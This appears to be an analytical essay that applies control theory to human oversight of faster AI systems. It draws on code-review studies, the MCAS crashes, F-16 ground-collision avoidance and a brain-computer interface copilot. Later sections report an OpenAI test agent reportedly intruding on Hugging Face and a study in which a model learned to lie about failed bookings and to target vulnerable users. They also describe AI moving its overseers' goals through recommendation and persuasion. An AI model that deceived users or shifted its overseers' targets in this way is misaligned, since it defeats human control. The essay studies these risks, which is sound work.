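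The same person can therefore be too slow for one loop but fast enough for the other. The person's rate has to exceed the combined growth rates of the errors that nothing else stabilises, and those errors may account for nearly all of the plant's instability or almost none of it. Chin and colleagues make the compatible point that losing control of a lower-level goal need not mean losing control of a higher-level one. In the cascade, for example, the person could not have cancelled the gusts but still decided where x came to rest.

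The person still has to check the target often enough, because its error doubles every hour. After a day without a check, the error is nearly 17 million times as large, unless something has stopped it earlier. The capacity to convey 10 bits a second doesn't help between checks. The doubling time therefore limits how long the person can wait before checking again, though a slow drift allows a longer wait.

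The person also cannot take over if the AI fails. The error would again double 20 times a second, and the person has neither the reaction time nor the capacity to stop it. A person can govern such a plant only while some fast regulator is working, so the backup has to be a second fast regulator or an automatic shutdown that leaves the plant stable, rather than a person told to be ready to intervene.

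This is a problem for rules that assign decisions by risk. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk matters alone but leave the final decision in high-risk ones to people. But a dangerous error may also grow fast. If it doubles every 0.05 seconds and the rule reserves the correction for a person, the correction will come too late. People can still decide beforehand what the AI should do about such errors, or refuse to use a plant that produces them.

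### Variables that the person does not sense

Real loops usually contain more than one quantity. Suppose three independent errors double 5, 4 and 3 times a second. A person with 10 bits a second and no delay could stabilise any two of them, since no pair adds up to more than 9. Stabilising all three would take more than 12 bits a second. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that each unstable growth rate requires its own reliable stream of messages through the channel, so spare capacity for one error can't make up for failing to report another.

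The person has to leave the third error to the AI or let it grow. If the AI holds it, the person may have chosen the target but can't know whether the AI is meeting it. The AI may equally be holding the error at a value its designers chose, or at one nobody chose. A person who senses only x could not tell these cases apart and would have no reason to feel that anything was missing.

If nobody regulates a variable, its error may go unnoticed until it is large. Let y be a second quantity whose error starts at 0.01 units and doubles every minute, and suppose this error shifts x by a hundredth of its own size. The person's display shows x to the nearest whole unit, so the shift doesn't appear until it reaches half a unit. By then, after a little over 12 minutes, y is 50 units off, and it will be 100 units off a minute later. If the AI is also regulating x well, it will cancel most of the shift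 and hide y's growth from the person for even longer.

An override button gives the person another action, but it can't help them control y if no display shows y. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* similarly argues that giving an AI agent more tools doesn't help it with distinctions it can't represent internally.

### Code review at one company

Software development provides some evidence about what happens when AI speeds up work that people check. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. If the change turns out badly, someone can revert it. The disturbances here include mistakes in the proposed changes, and review is one way to catch them.

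*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Output per active developer roughly doubled, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

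| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if the channel was already full, although the study did not test whether reviewers could have commented on more. If the shares and totals are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

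The human stage did not get faster either. After allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. The company kept up by letting more work bypass the reviewers.

If the capacity view is right, mistakes should then have got through. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the other view, that people can leave much of the checking to something faster, but only weakly, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and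 conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Most of the AI-authored changes came near the end of the period, so an error that takes a year to cause trouble would hardly have appeared in the data.

The company, the slow target-setter in this case, came close to its target in the tenth month, but output changed by only about 10 per cent around the announcement, and most of the gain built up as individual developers used AI more. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests, which captured the extra output but not how much of it people read. Depth of review was in effect an unsensed variable, and it drifted as people read less of the output.

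This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools. Under the strictest comparison, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, less than the doubling in the raw figures.

### Whether review falls behind elsewhere

A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found a smaller gap across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use, much the same as in early 2024, before agentic tools arrived. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The review rate fell furthest, from about 50 per cent to below 30, among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Human comments per thousand lines of code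 fell for every group, so reviews became thinner even where the review rate held steady.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the opposite trend. The share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14 per cent for human work. The study calculated a rate for each repository before combining them, so that the largest projects would not dominate. This may explain part of the disagreement, because overload would be worst in the projects that produce the most changes.

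Projects that merged some work without review seemed to choose what to skip. They left 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of bug fixes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* interprets this as sorting by perceived risk. Such sorting is a sensible use of limited review capacity, and it suggests that falling review is not inevitable. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because a project relies on tests to detect other mistakes. A faulty test acts as a faulty sensor and can hide errors that a reviewer might otherwise have caught.

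### The interval in July 2026

A much longer delay occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first discussed the intrusion around 20 July. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

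According to these dates, OpenAI's staff found the clues seven or eight days after the intrusion began and five or six days after it ended, so finding them can't have stopped it. OpenAI's human loop was too slow to regulate the intrusion, though it could still change the rules for later tests.

Sources told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, which is a limit on sensing. But at 10 bits a second, one person could convey about six million bits in a week, and reporting that the company's own agent was responsible would take very few. The relevant evidence was in the logs, so the delay probably depended more on when people looked, and at what, than on how fast they could think. An error that doubled daily would have grown 128-fold between 11 and 18 July.

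## Which component prevails when the two aim at different values

A person may check x often enough and still not get the value they want, because the AI may be holding x at a different value. In the cascade, the AI took its target from the person. Suppose instead that both act on x directly, and the person's target is 10 while the AI's is 0. The result depends on how hard each pushes x and how long each can keep pushing.

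### Adding up two pushes

Let d be the distance that a disturbance would move x if nobody responded. The person pushes towards a target r₁ with gain k₁, and the AI pushes towards r₂ with gain k₂. Then

x = d + k₁(r₁ − x) + k₂(r₂ − x),

and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (d + k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (1 + k₁ + k₂).

Suppose there is no disturbance, the person has a gain of 5 and a target of 10, and the AI has a gain of 95 and a target of 0. Then x is 50/101, or about 0.5, which is close to the AI's target because the AI has the higher gain. The person pushes up by about 47.5 and the AI pushes down by about 47, so their efforts nearly cancel and x moves by only half a unit.

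Someone who saw only x would not notice the effort, because x behaves as it would under a single regulator with a gain of 100 and a target of 0.5. A disturbance of 10 raises x by 0.1 in either case. The target of 0.5 is the average of the person's and the AI's targets, weighted by their gains, and neither of them chose it.

Kent McClelland, a sociologist who works with perceptual control theory, uses the term "collective control" for cases where several people control the same thing. The term also fits the person and the AI, but their gains are very unequal. If two people have equal gains, x ends up about halfway between their targets. If the person's gain is 5 and the AI's is 95, x ends up only about a twentieth of the way from the AI's target to the person's, and the person would have to raise their gain to 95 to bring x to the midpoint.

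Two controllers can have different targets without coming into conflict. Williams (1993), in *Closed Loop*, printed a discussion about conflict among perceptual control theorists, including McClelland. One contributor points out that a subgroup can follow its own rules of grammar, and the worst result is that everyone else understands it less well. Each speaker controls their own sentences, so no speaker interferes with another. The person and the AI, however, are in conflict because x can't be at 10 and 0 at once.

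The two can also conflict when they have the same target. If the AI's gauge reads b units too high, the AI pushes with k₂(r₂ − x − b), as it would with an accurate gauge and a target of r₂ − b. So if both targets are 10 and the AI's gauge reads 10 units too high, x again settles near 0.5.

### When neither stops pushing

With fixed gains, each push settles at some size. Suppose instead that each component keeps adding to its push for as long as it sees an error, the person at a rate of 1 and the AI at a rate of 100. Write p for the person's push and a for the AI's:

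x = p + a

p′ = 1(10 − x)

a′ = 100(0 − x).

Adding the last two lines gives x′ = 10 − 101x, so x settles at 10/101, or about 0.1, within a twentieth of a second. The two pushes, however, keep growing in opposite directions. The person's error is still 9.9, so the person adds 9.9 to p every second. The AI's error is only 0.1, but it responds a hundred times as strongly, so it subtracts 9.9 from a every second.

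Real components have limited output. Suppose the AI can exert at most 50 units and the person at most 100. The AI reaches its limit after about five seconds. From then on it pushes against the person with a constant 50 units, which the person overcomes like any other lasting disturbance. x is at 6.4 one second after the AI reaches its limit and at 9.5 after three seconds, and it ends at 10.

Speed therefore decides the first five seconds, and output range decides the end. Making the AI faster would not help it last. In general, each push grows at a rate of

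k₁k₂(r₁ − r₂) / (k₁ + k₂),

where the k's are now the two rates, and this depends mostly on the slower of the two. An AI ten times as fast would still reach its limit after five seconds. A person twice as fast would exhaust the AI in about two and a half.

| Person's limit | AI's limit | Where x ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |

Without a disturbance, x ends at the person's limit minus the AI's limit, but stays between 0 and 10. At either of those values, the person or the AI has reached its target and stops pushing harder.

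In the second row, both components are at their limits and x is at 5, which is neither component's target. If a disturbance moves x to 7, it stays there. The person's target is higher and the AI's is lower, but neither can push any harder. Two strong regulators with different targets can therefore leave x unregulated between those targets, even though either could have held it steady alone.

Ending the conflict suddenly is also risky. After four seconds, the person is pushing up and the AI is pushing down, each by about 40. If someone disconnects the AI then, x jumps to about 40, four times what the person wanted, and is still at 21 a second later.

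This is a worked model with invented numbers. A real person might give up, or notice how hard they were pushing and ask why. In the model, x also stays at the wrong value for five seconds without consequences, which may be too long for an aircraft near the ground.

### Twenty-six commands on Lion Air flight 610

Pilots and an automatic system opposed each other in this way before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System or MCAS, was a fixed control rule and not AI. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls if it gets too large.)

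Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the sequence second by second. MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor at a time, and on this flight the left sensor was reading far too high, at one moment 18 degrees while the right sensor read −3. The false reading made MCAS act as if its target differed from the pilots', although neither they nor its designers wanted the aircraft to dive.

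MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The flaps finished retracting at 23:25:27 UTC, and MCAS began pushing the nose down in the same second. KNKT's log lists 26 nose-down commands between then and the end of the recording six and a half minutes later. The trade publication AirInsight reports the same number.

The crew, mostly the captain, answered each of the first 21 MCAS commands with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser back. MCAS typically ran for a few seconds, and the crew then trimmed nose-up for three to nine seconds. The aircraft stayed at roughly 5,000 feet. The commands came about every 16 seconds, so answering them required far less than 10 bits a second, and the limit on a person's channel capacity can't explain the crash.

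Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's cockpit transcript contains no exchange about trim at the handover. The first officer also trimmed nose-up, but for much shorter periods. Lower numbers on the trim scale mean more nose-down. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the next command began.

| MCAS command began | Its length | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim recorded | Pull on the column |
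|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:53 | to the end of the recording | none | not given | not given |

Over the first four of these commands, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for 10. He made up the difference by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. This resembles the model in which neither side stops pushing. As the stabiliser moved further, the first officer pulled harder against it, and he reached his limit before MCAS did.

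### What limited the pilots

Lion Air's operations manual makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, and the pilots' trim switches immediately overrode any automatic trim command. But MCAS reset five seconds after a pilot released the switch, and if the sensor still read high, it issued another command. The pilots could override every command and still end up with the trim further nose-down if they trimmed back less than MCAS had trimmed forward.

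According to KNKT, the designers assumed that crews would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim each time. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS, which used the higher of two speeds.

Pulling harder on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any nose-down trim, which would have let the pilots prevail. But MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the first officer's switching module to suspend the cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

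Investigators tested these limits in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018. The aircraft remained controllable as long as the crew fully countered MCAS with the trim switches. When they used only short bursts of trim, as on the accident flight, the errors accumulated until they could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS commands without opposing trim, one participant called the column "too heavy". The crews also found it hard to handle the repeated commands, the checklist and the radio calls together. On the accident flight, the first officer had spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

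The pilots could have stopped the automatic trim with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, which removed power from the stabiliser's motor. In the model, this corresponds to preventing the AI from adding to its push. AirInsight reports that the captain of the same aircraft's previous flight faced the same nose-down commands and switched off the automatic trim, and the flight landed. On flight 610 the stabiliser kept moving, so the motor must still have had power.

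The two flights had the same aircraft and much the same fault. The outcome differed because one captain disabled the opposing output instead of matching it, which required him to recognise that something was trimming the aircraft against him. A person with a nominally larger output range may never use it if they don't know what they are opposing.

### Four commands on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

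On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

The false reading affected the autopilot before it affected MCAS. The aircraft's computers calculated a minimum safe speed that was too high, and the autopilot used it as its target and pitched the aircraft down to reach it. The autopilot was regulating correctly, but nobody on board had chosen the target. It disconnected after 32 seconds.

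MCAS then issued only four commands. The first lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser to 2.1 units, compared with a takeoff setting of 5.6. The captain pulled back on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force and trimmed nose-up. The second command came five seconds after he stopped trimming. The third did not move the stabiliser, which is consistent with the crew having used the cutout switches.

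The cutout switches stop the motor from moving the stabiliser any further, but they do not reverse the movement that has already accumulated. They also disable the pilots' own electric trim, so the pilots can then move the stabiliser only by turning a pair of wheels by hand. More than two and a half minutes later, the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units and the crew was still pulling with about 100 pounds of force. The motor must have had power again by then, because the crew made a short electric trim input. Five seconds after that input ended, a fourth command moved the stabiliser to 1 unit.

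Near the end of that command, the average pull fell from 100 pounds to 78 over three and a half seconds. In that time the aircraft went from half a degree nose-up to nearly eight degrees nose-down. The stabiliser was also moving, so the weaker pull was not the only cause. The crew then pulled with up to 110 pounds of force, but the nose kept dropping. The recorders stopped about 23 seconds after the fourth command began.

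The position of the stabiliser and the force on the column would have been much better guides to which side was winning than the number of commands, because they show how much of its range each side had left. Lion Air's crew withstood 21 commands, whereas the Ethiopian crew lost after four, one of which did nothing.

### Taking over for a few seconds

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an automatic ground-collision avoidance system designed to override the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system uses navigation data, a terrain map and the aircraft's performance to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*,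 explain that such a system flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

Pilots insisted on final authority, so the system's developers at first let them override it at any time during the manoeuvre, according to an account of the test programme by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The developers changed their minds after testing. Mark Skoog, a member of the team, said that overriding the system for only 0.3 seconds had lost the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. An aircraft descending at 800 feet a second loses 240 feet in that time, and more while it rebuilds the pull.

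The team chose a rule that locked pilots out of roll and yaw but let them pull up harder than the system did, within the aircraft's limits. Pilots could still turn the system off with a paddle switch on the control stick. A pilot can therefore add to the system's input or switch it off, but can't partly oppose it, so the two outputs can't build up against each other as they did on the 737 MAX.

| | MCAS as first delivered | Automatic ground-collision avoidance |
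|---|---|---|
| Acts on | A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor | A predicted collision with the ground |
| Stops | After each command, then repeats while the reading stays high | When the aircraft is out of danger |
| Pilot's partial opposition | Possible, by trimming or pulling | Locked out in roll and yaw in the test programme |
| Off switch | Also disables the pilots' electric trim | Returns the aircraft to the pilot |

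The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also says that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. However, the 98 per cent is the laboratory's claim about its own technology, and the count of saves leaves out any pull-ups that pilots did not need.

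Air Combat Command describes one save in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. His instructor saw the aircraft fall and knew the student could not wake up in time. With less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed by itself.

Leaving the decision to the pilot had worked less well. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had earlier carried six systems that only gave warnings. They could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often gave warnings so early that pilots ignored them or turned them off. A system that acts only at the last instant conflicts with the pilot less often, which may be why pilots tolerate it.

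In most of the cases in this record, the F-16 pilot and the system both aim to avoid the ground, and the pilot has misjudged the situation or stopped responding to it. An unconscious pilot isn't opposing the system at all. The record is therefore not evidence that the faster component should win conflicts. The override rule matters most when the system is wrong, for instance because its terrain map is out of date, and a count of successful rescues doesn't measure how often that happens or how well the paddle switch deals with it.

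### An AI copilot for a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface makes the person's side of the contest much weaker, because the person acts only through a noisy signal. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that helped people move a cursor and a robotic arm. The people wore scalp electrodes and needed no implants. According to UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the AI helps infer what the user intends.

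Four people completed the study, one of whom was paralysed. Each had five sessions in February and March 2024. The researchers also tested two other people with paralysis for a day each, but stopped because the decoder could not reliably read their attempted leg movements. The results therefore apply to people whose brain signals the decoder could already read.

The researchers took care to ensure that the signal came from intended movement and not from the eyes, since people usually look where they want the cursor to go. In one training task, the words "left leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so the decoder could not use gaze direction to infer the intended movement. When tested, the trained decoder identified which of the eight places a person was attending to no better than chance.

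In the cursor task, a target appeared at one of eight points around a circle. The participant had 24 seconds to reach it and had to hold the cursor there for half a second. The researchers trained the copilot, a neural network, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful actions. With the copilot's help, the participant with paralysis hit targets 3.9 times as often, according to the study's abstract, which Special Education Today quotes.

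The division of control is easier to see in the robotic arm task. Four blocks and four crosses lay on a table, and the participant had to move a particular block to a particular cross. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and crosses. The participant steered the arm across the table, and the copilot picked up or put down the block once the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross.

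| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| S2, with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Altogether, successes rose from 25 to 73 out of 112 with the copilot. Some of that gain has little to do with inferring intentions. The copilot took over picking up and placing blocks, which generally took more attempts without it, even in successful trials.

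This arrangement avoids most of the pushing that the equations describe. The person alone decides where the arm goes until it comes within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross, where the copilot alone controls it. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, which left at least about 7 centimetres between the copilot's circles, so a person who steered well could avoid the wrong ones.

If a person steered badly and the arm drifted over the wrong block, the copilot's rule was to pick up that block. In a longer task, participants moved four blocks in a set order and could repair such mistakes by moving a block again. In the single-block task, the trial ended as soon as a block was put down anywhere, so some of the 22 trials that S2 failed with the copilot may have ended with such a mistake.

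An earlier version of the copilot, used in four of S2's seven trials in the longer task, relied more on guesswork. It also took account of the direction the person was steering, and acted only on the block or cross that scored highest. Twice it failed to place a block on a cross that the arm had reached, and once it passed over the right block and picked up a wrong one. Each mistake added about 5 to 18 seconds. Three mistakes in so few trials are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they are the study's clearest examples of a copilot acting on the wrong goal.

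The cases in which the copilot and the person aimed at different goals happened by accident. The study's supplementary methods describe no trials in which the researchers deliberately gave the copilot a wrong goal to see whether the person could still prevail. They could have shifted the copilot's record of a cross's position by a few centimetres and counted how often participants got the block to the real cross. The high success rates show that the copilot helps when its rule fits what the person wants, but they don't show what a person can do when it doesn't.

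That gap will matter more if copilots begin to act earlier. In the Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee, who co-wrote the study, said that more general models could greatly expand the copilot's ability to infer intent and adapt in real time. A copilot that recognised the right block from the first slight movement would save the person a lot of slow steering. If it guessed wrong, the person would have to steer against it all the way across the table, using the same weak signal that made the copilot necessary.

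## Whether the faster component can change what the slower one aims at

In the contests between the person and the AI, the person's target stayed at 10 however hard the AI pushed towards 0. If the AI could instead get the person to want 0, the pushing would stop, x would settle at 0, and the person would have no complaint.

Much of the disagreement between the first two views depends on whether the AI can change the person's target, because a slow person governs only by choosing that target. If the AI can change the choice, it can obey the person perfectly and x will still end up where the AI led the person to want it.

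### The person as part of the plant

In a diagram of the cascade of person and AI, arrows run from the person's target r to the AI's target s, from s to the AI's push, and from the push to x, which the disturbance also affects. Arrows also run from x back to the AI and to the person, who compares x with r. This comparison can lead the person to change s, but not r, so no arrow in the diagram ends at r.

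The second diagram adds an arrow from the AI to r. This arrow might stand for a screen, a conversation or an electrode. The AI's output now changes the person's target, so the person is part of the AI's plant. By Ashby's definition, r dominated the rest of the loop in the first diagram because it affected everything else and nothing affected it, but in the second diagram neither dominates the other.

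Teachers, friends and advertisers all influence what people aim at, but regulating r takes more than influence. The AI has to sense r, for example through the person's clicks or instructions, and change its output when r moves away from some value. An AI that always displays 0 may draw r towards 0 without regulating it, as a bowl draws a ball to the bottom. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask the person to aim at 5, see whether r drifts back, and then repeat the test with the AI unable to see the person's clicks.

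An AI may also have a reason to move r even if it has no preferred value for x. If its designers reward it for keeping the gap between x and r small, it can reduce the gap by moving either one, and r may be easier to move.

Chin and colleagues argue that people have to keep setting and resetting their goals to stay in control, and that one way to fail is to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. A person whose target had drifted could therefore lose control even while x matched r exactly.

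### How long the original target lasts

Suppose that at each step the person's target moves a fixed fraction f of the way towards a displayed value m:

r(n + 1) = r(n) + f(m − r(n)).

After n steps,

r(n) = m + (1 − f)ⁿ(r(0) − m),

so the share of the original target that survives is (1 − f)ⁿ. If the person starts at 10, the display always shows 0 and f is 5 per cent, the target is 9.5 after one step, 4.9 after 14 and 1.0 after 45.

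| Fraction moved at each step | Steps until half or less survives | Steps until a tenth or less survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

At 1 per cent, no single step moves the target by more than 0.1. A person who looked at the display once a second would lose half of the original target in just over a minute, and one who looked once a day would lose half in about ten weeks.

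People might ignore a display that is far from what they want. An AI that could sense r could avoid this by always showing a value one unit below the person's current target. At 5 per cent, r would then fall by 0.05 at each step and take 180 steps to reach 1, instead of 45.

The example leaves out anything that pulls the person back. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, include such a pull in a model of someone reading a news site. In the notation used here, their rule is

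r(n + 1) = αr(0) + βr(n) + γm,

where the three weights add up to 1. The first term is a permanent attachment to the original opinion. With a constant display, r settles at (αr(0) + γm)/(α + γ). If α and γ are both 0.15, half of the original survives however long the display continues, and the person who started at 10 settles at 5. If α is zero, none of it survives. How much of a target the AI can eventually replace therefore depends on whether people have such an anchor and how strong it is.

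### Filtering what the person sees

In Rossi and colleagues' full model, opinions run from −1 to 1 and every article takes one side or the other. The reader is more likely to click on articles that agree with their opinion, but each headline shifts that opinion whether they click or not. The site shows the side with the better click record 95 per cent of the time. It can settle on either side for a reader who starts at 0.3. With the weights above, the formulas give that reader an average opinion of 0.6 if the site settles on the positive side and −0.3 if it settles on the negative side. The site selects articles only for clicks, so it moves the reader without aiming at any particular opinion. The model has only one reader and contains no data about real people.

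Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) supply such data in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of the social network X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In the other, X's algorithm chose and ordered the posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow.

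Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On a combined index of policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party identification did not detectably change. The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that opinions about current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which would correspond to a larger α for identity.

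Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. So removing the AI's arrow to r may not restore the original target, at least not within seven weeks. This asymmetry between switching an algorithm on and switching it off may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that switching one off had no effect on political attitudes.

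The experiment shows that a filter can move people's opinions, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm was steering them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examined such steering in simulation. The simulated users became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences moved to certain regions. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and a second, myopic one to consider only the next choice.

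The long-term recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. But when the same choices were scored by the users' original preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The users had come to like things they would once have been indifferent to. Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that shifting preferences would raise engagement, so the result demonstrates an incentive and does not measure how often real recommenders act on it.

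### Persuading the person

The evidence for direct argument is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

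| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

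The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of less than two points either way. Output per second is the kind of capacity the first view emphasises, and here it helped the AI change what people wanted. Because the restriction changed both speed and length, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

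Most of the advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the groups the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. People had little defence against false claims, since their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

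Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This looks more like Rossi and colleagues' anchored reader than the person who drifts all the way to the display. But the follow-up measured the effect of isolated conversations, whereas a person who works with an AI talks to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

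In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so these experiments measure how well an AI can persuade people, not whether it would try to. The participants also were not responsible for supervising it. An AI would need the same skill to persuade its own overseers to change their targets, but extending these results to overseers is still conjecture.

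*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence people without being instructed to. The model, a small one, was repeatedly retrained on ratings from simulated users. In one task, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users tended to rate it badly if it admitted the failure. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Since it could not bring x to r, it also learned a way to try to move r, which was to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip, given the weather.

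When a second model filtered bad conversations out of the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of bookings instead of lying about them. In another task, modelled on therapy, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them while treating the rest properly. A check on average behaviour could easily miss this, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly changed.

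Language models played the users, and the researchers had designed their ratings to be exploitable, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable. The study does show that ordinary training for user approval can produce attempts to change the user's target, even when nobody wanted them.

### Stimulating the brain directly

A device with write access to the brain could bypass the senses. niplav argues that this would make it easier for an unaligned AI to take over a person, because the brain has had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Restricting the device to a few bits and a small region might not help much, because the brain isn't divided into isolated modules, and would also make the device less useful.

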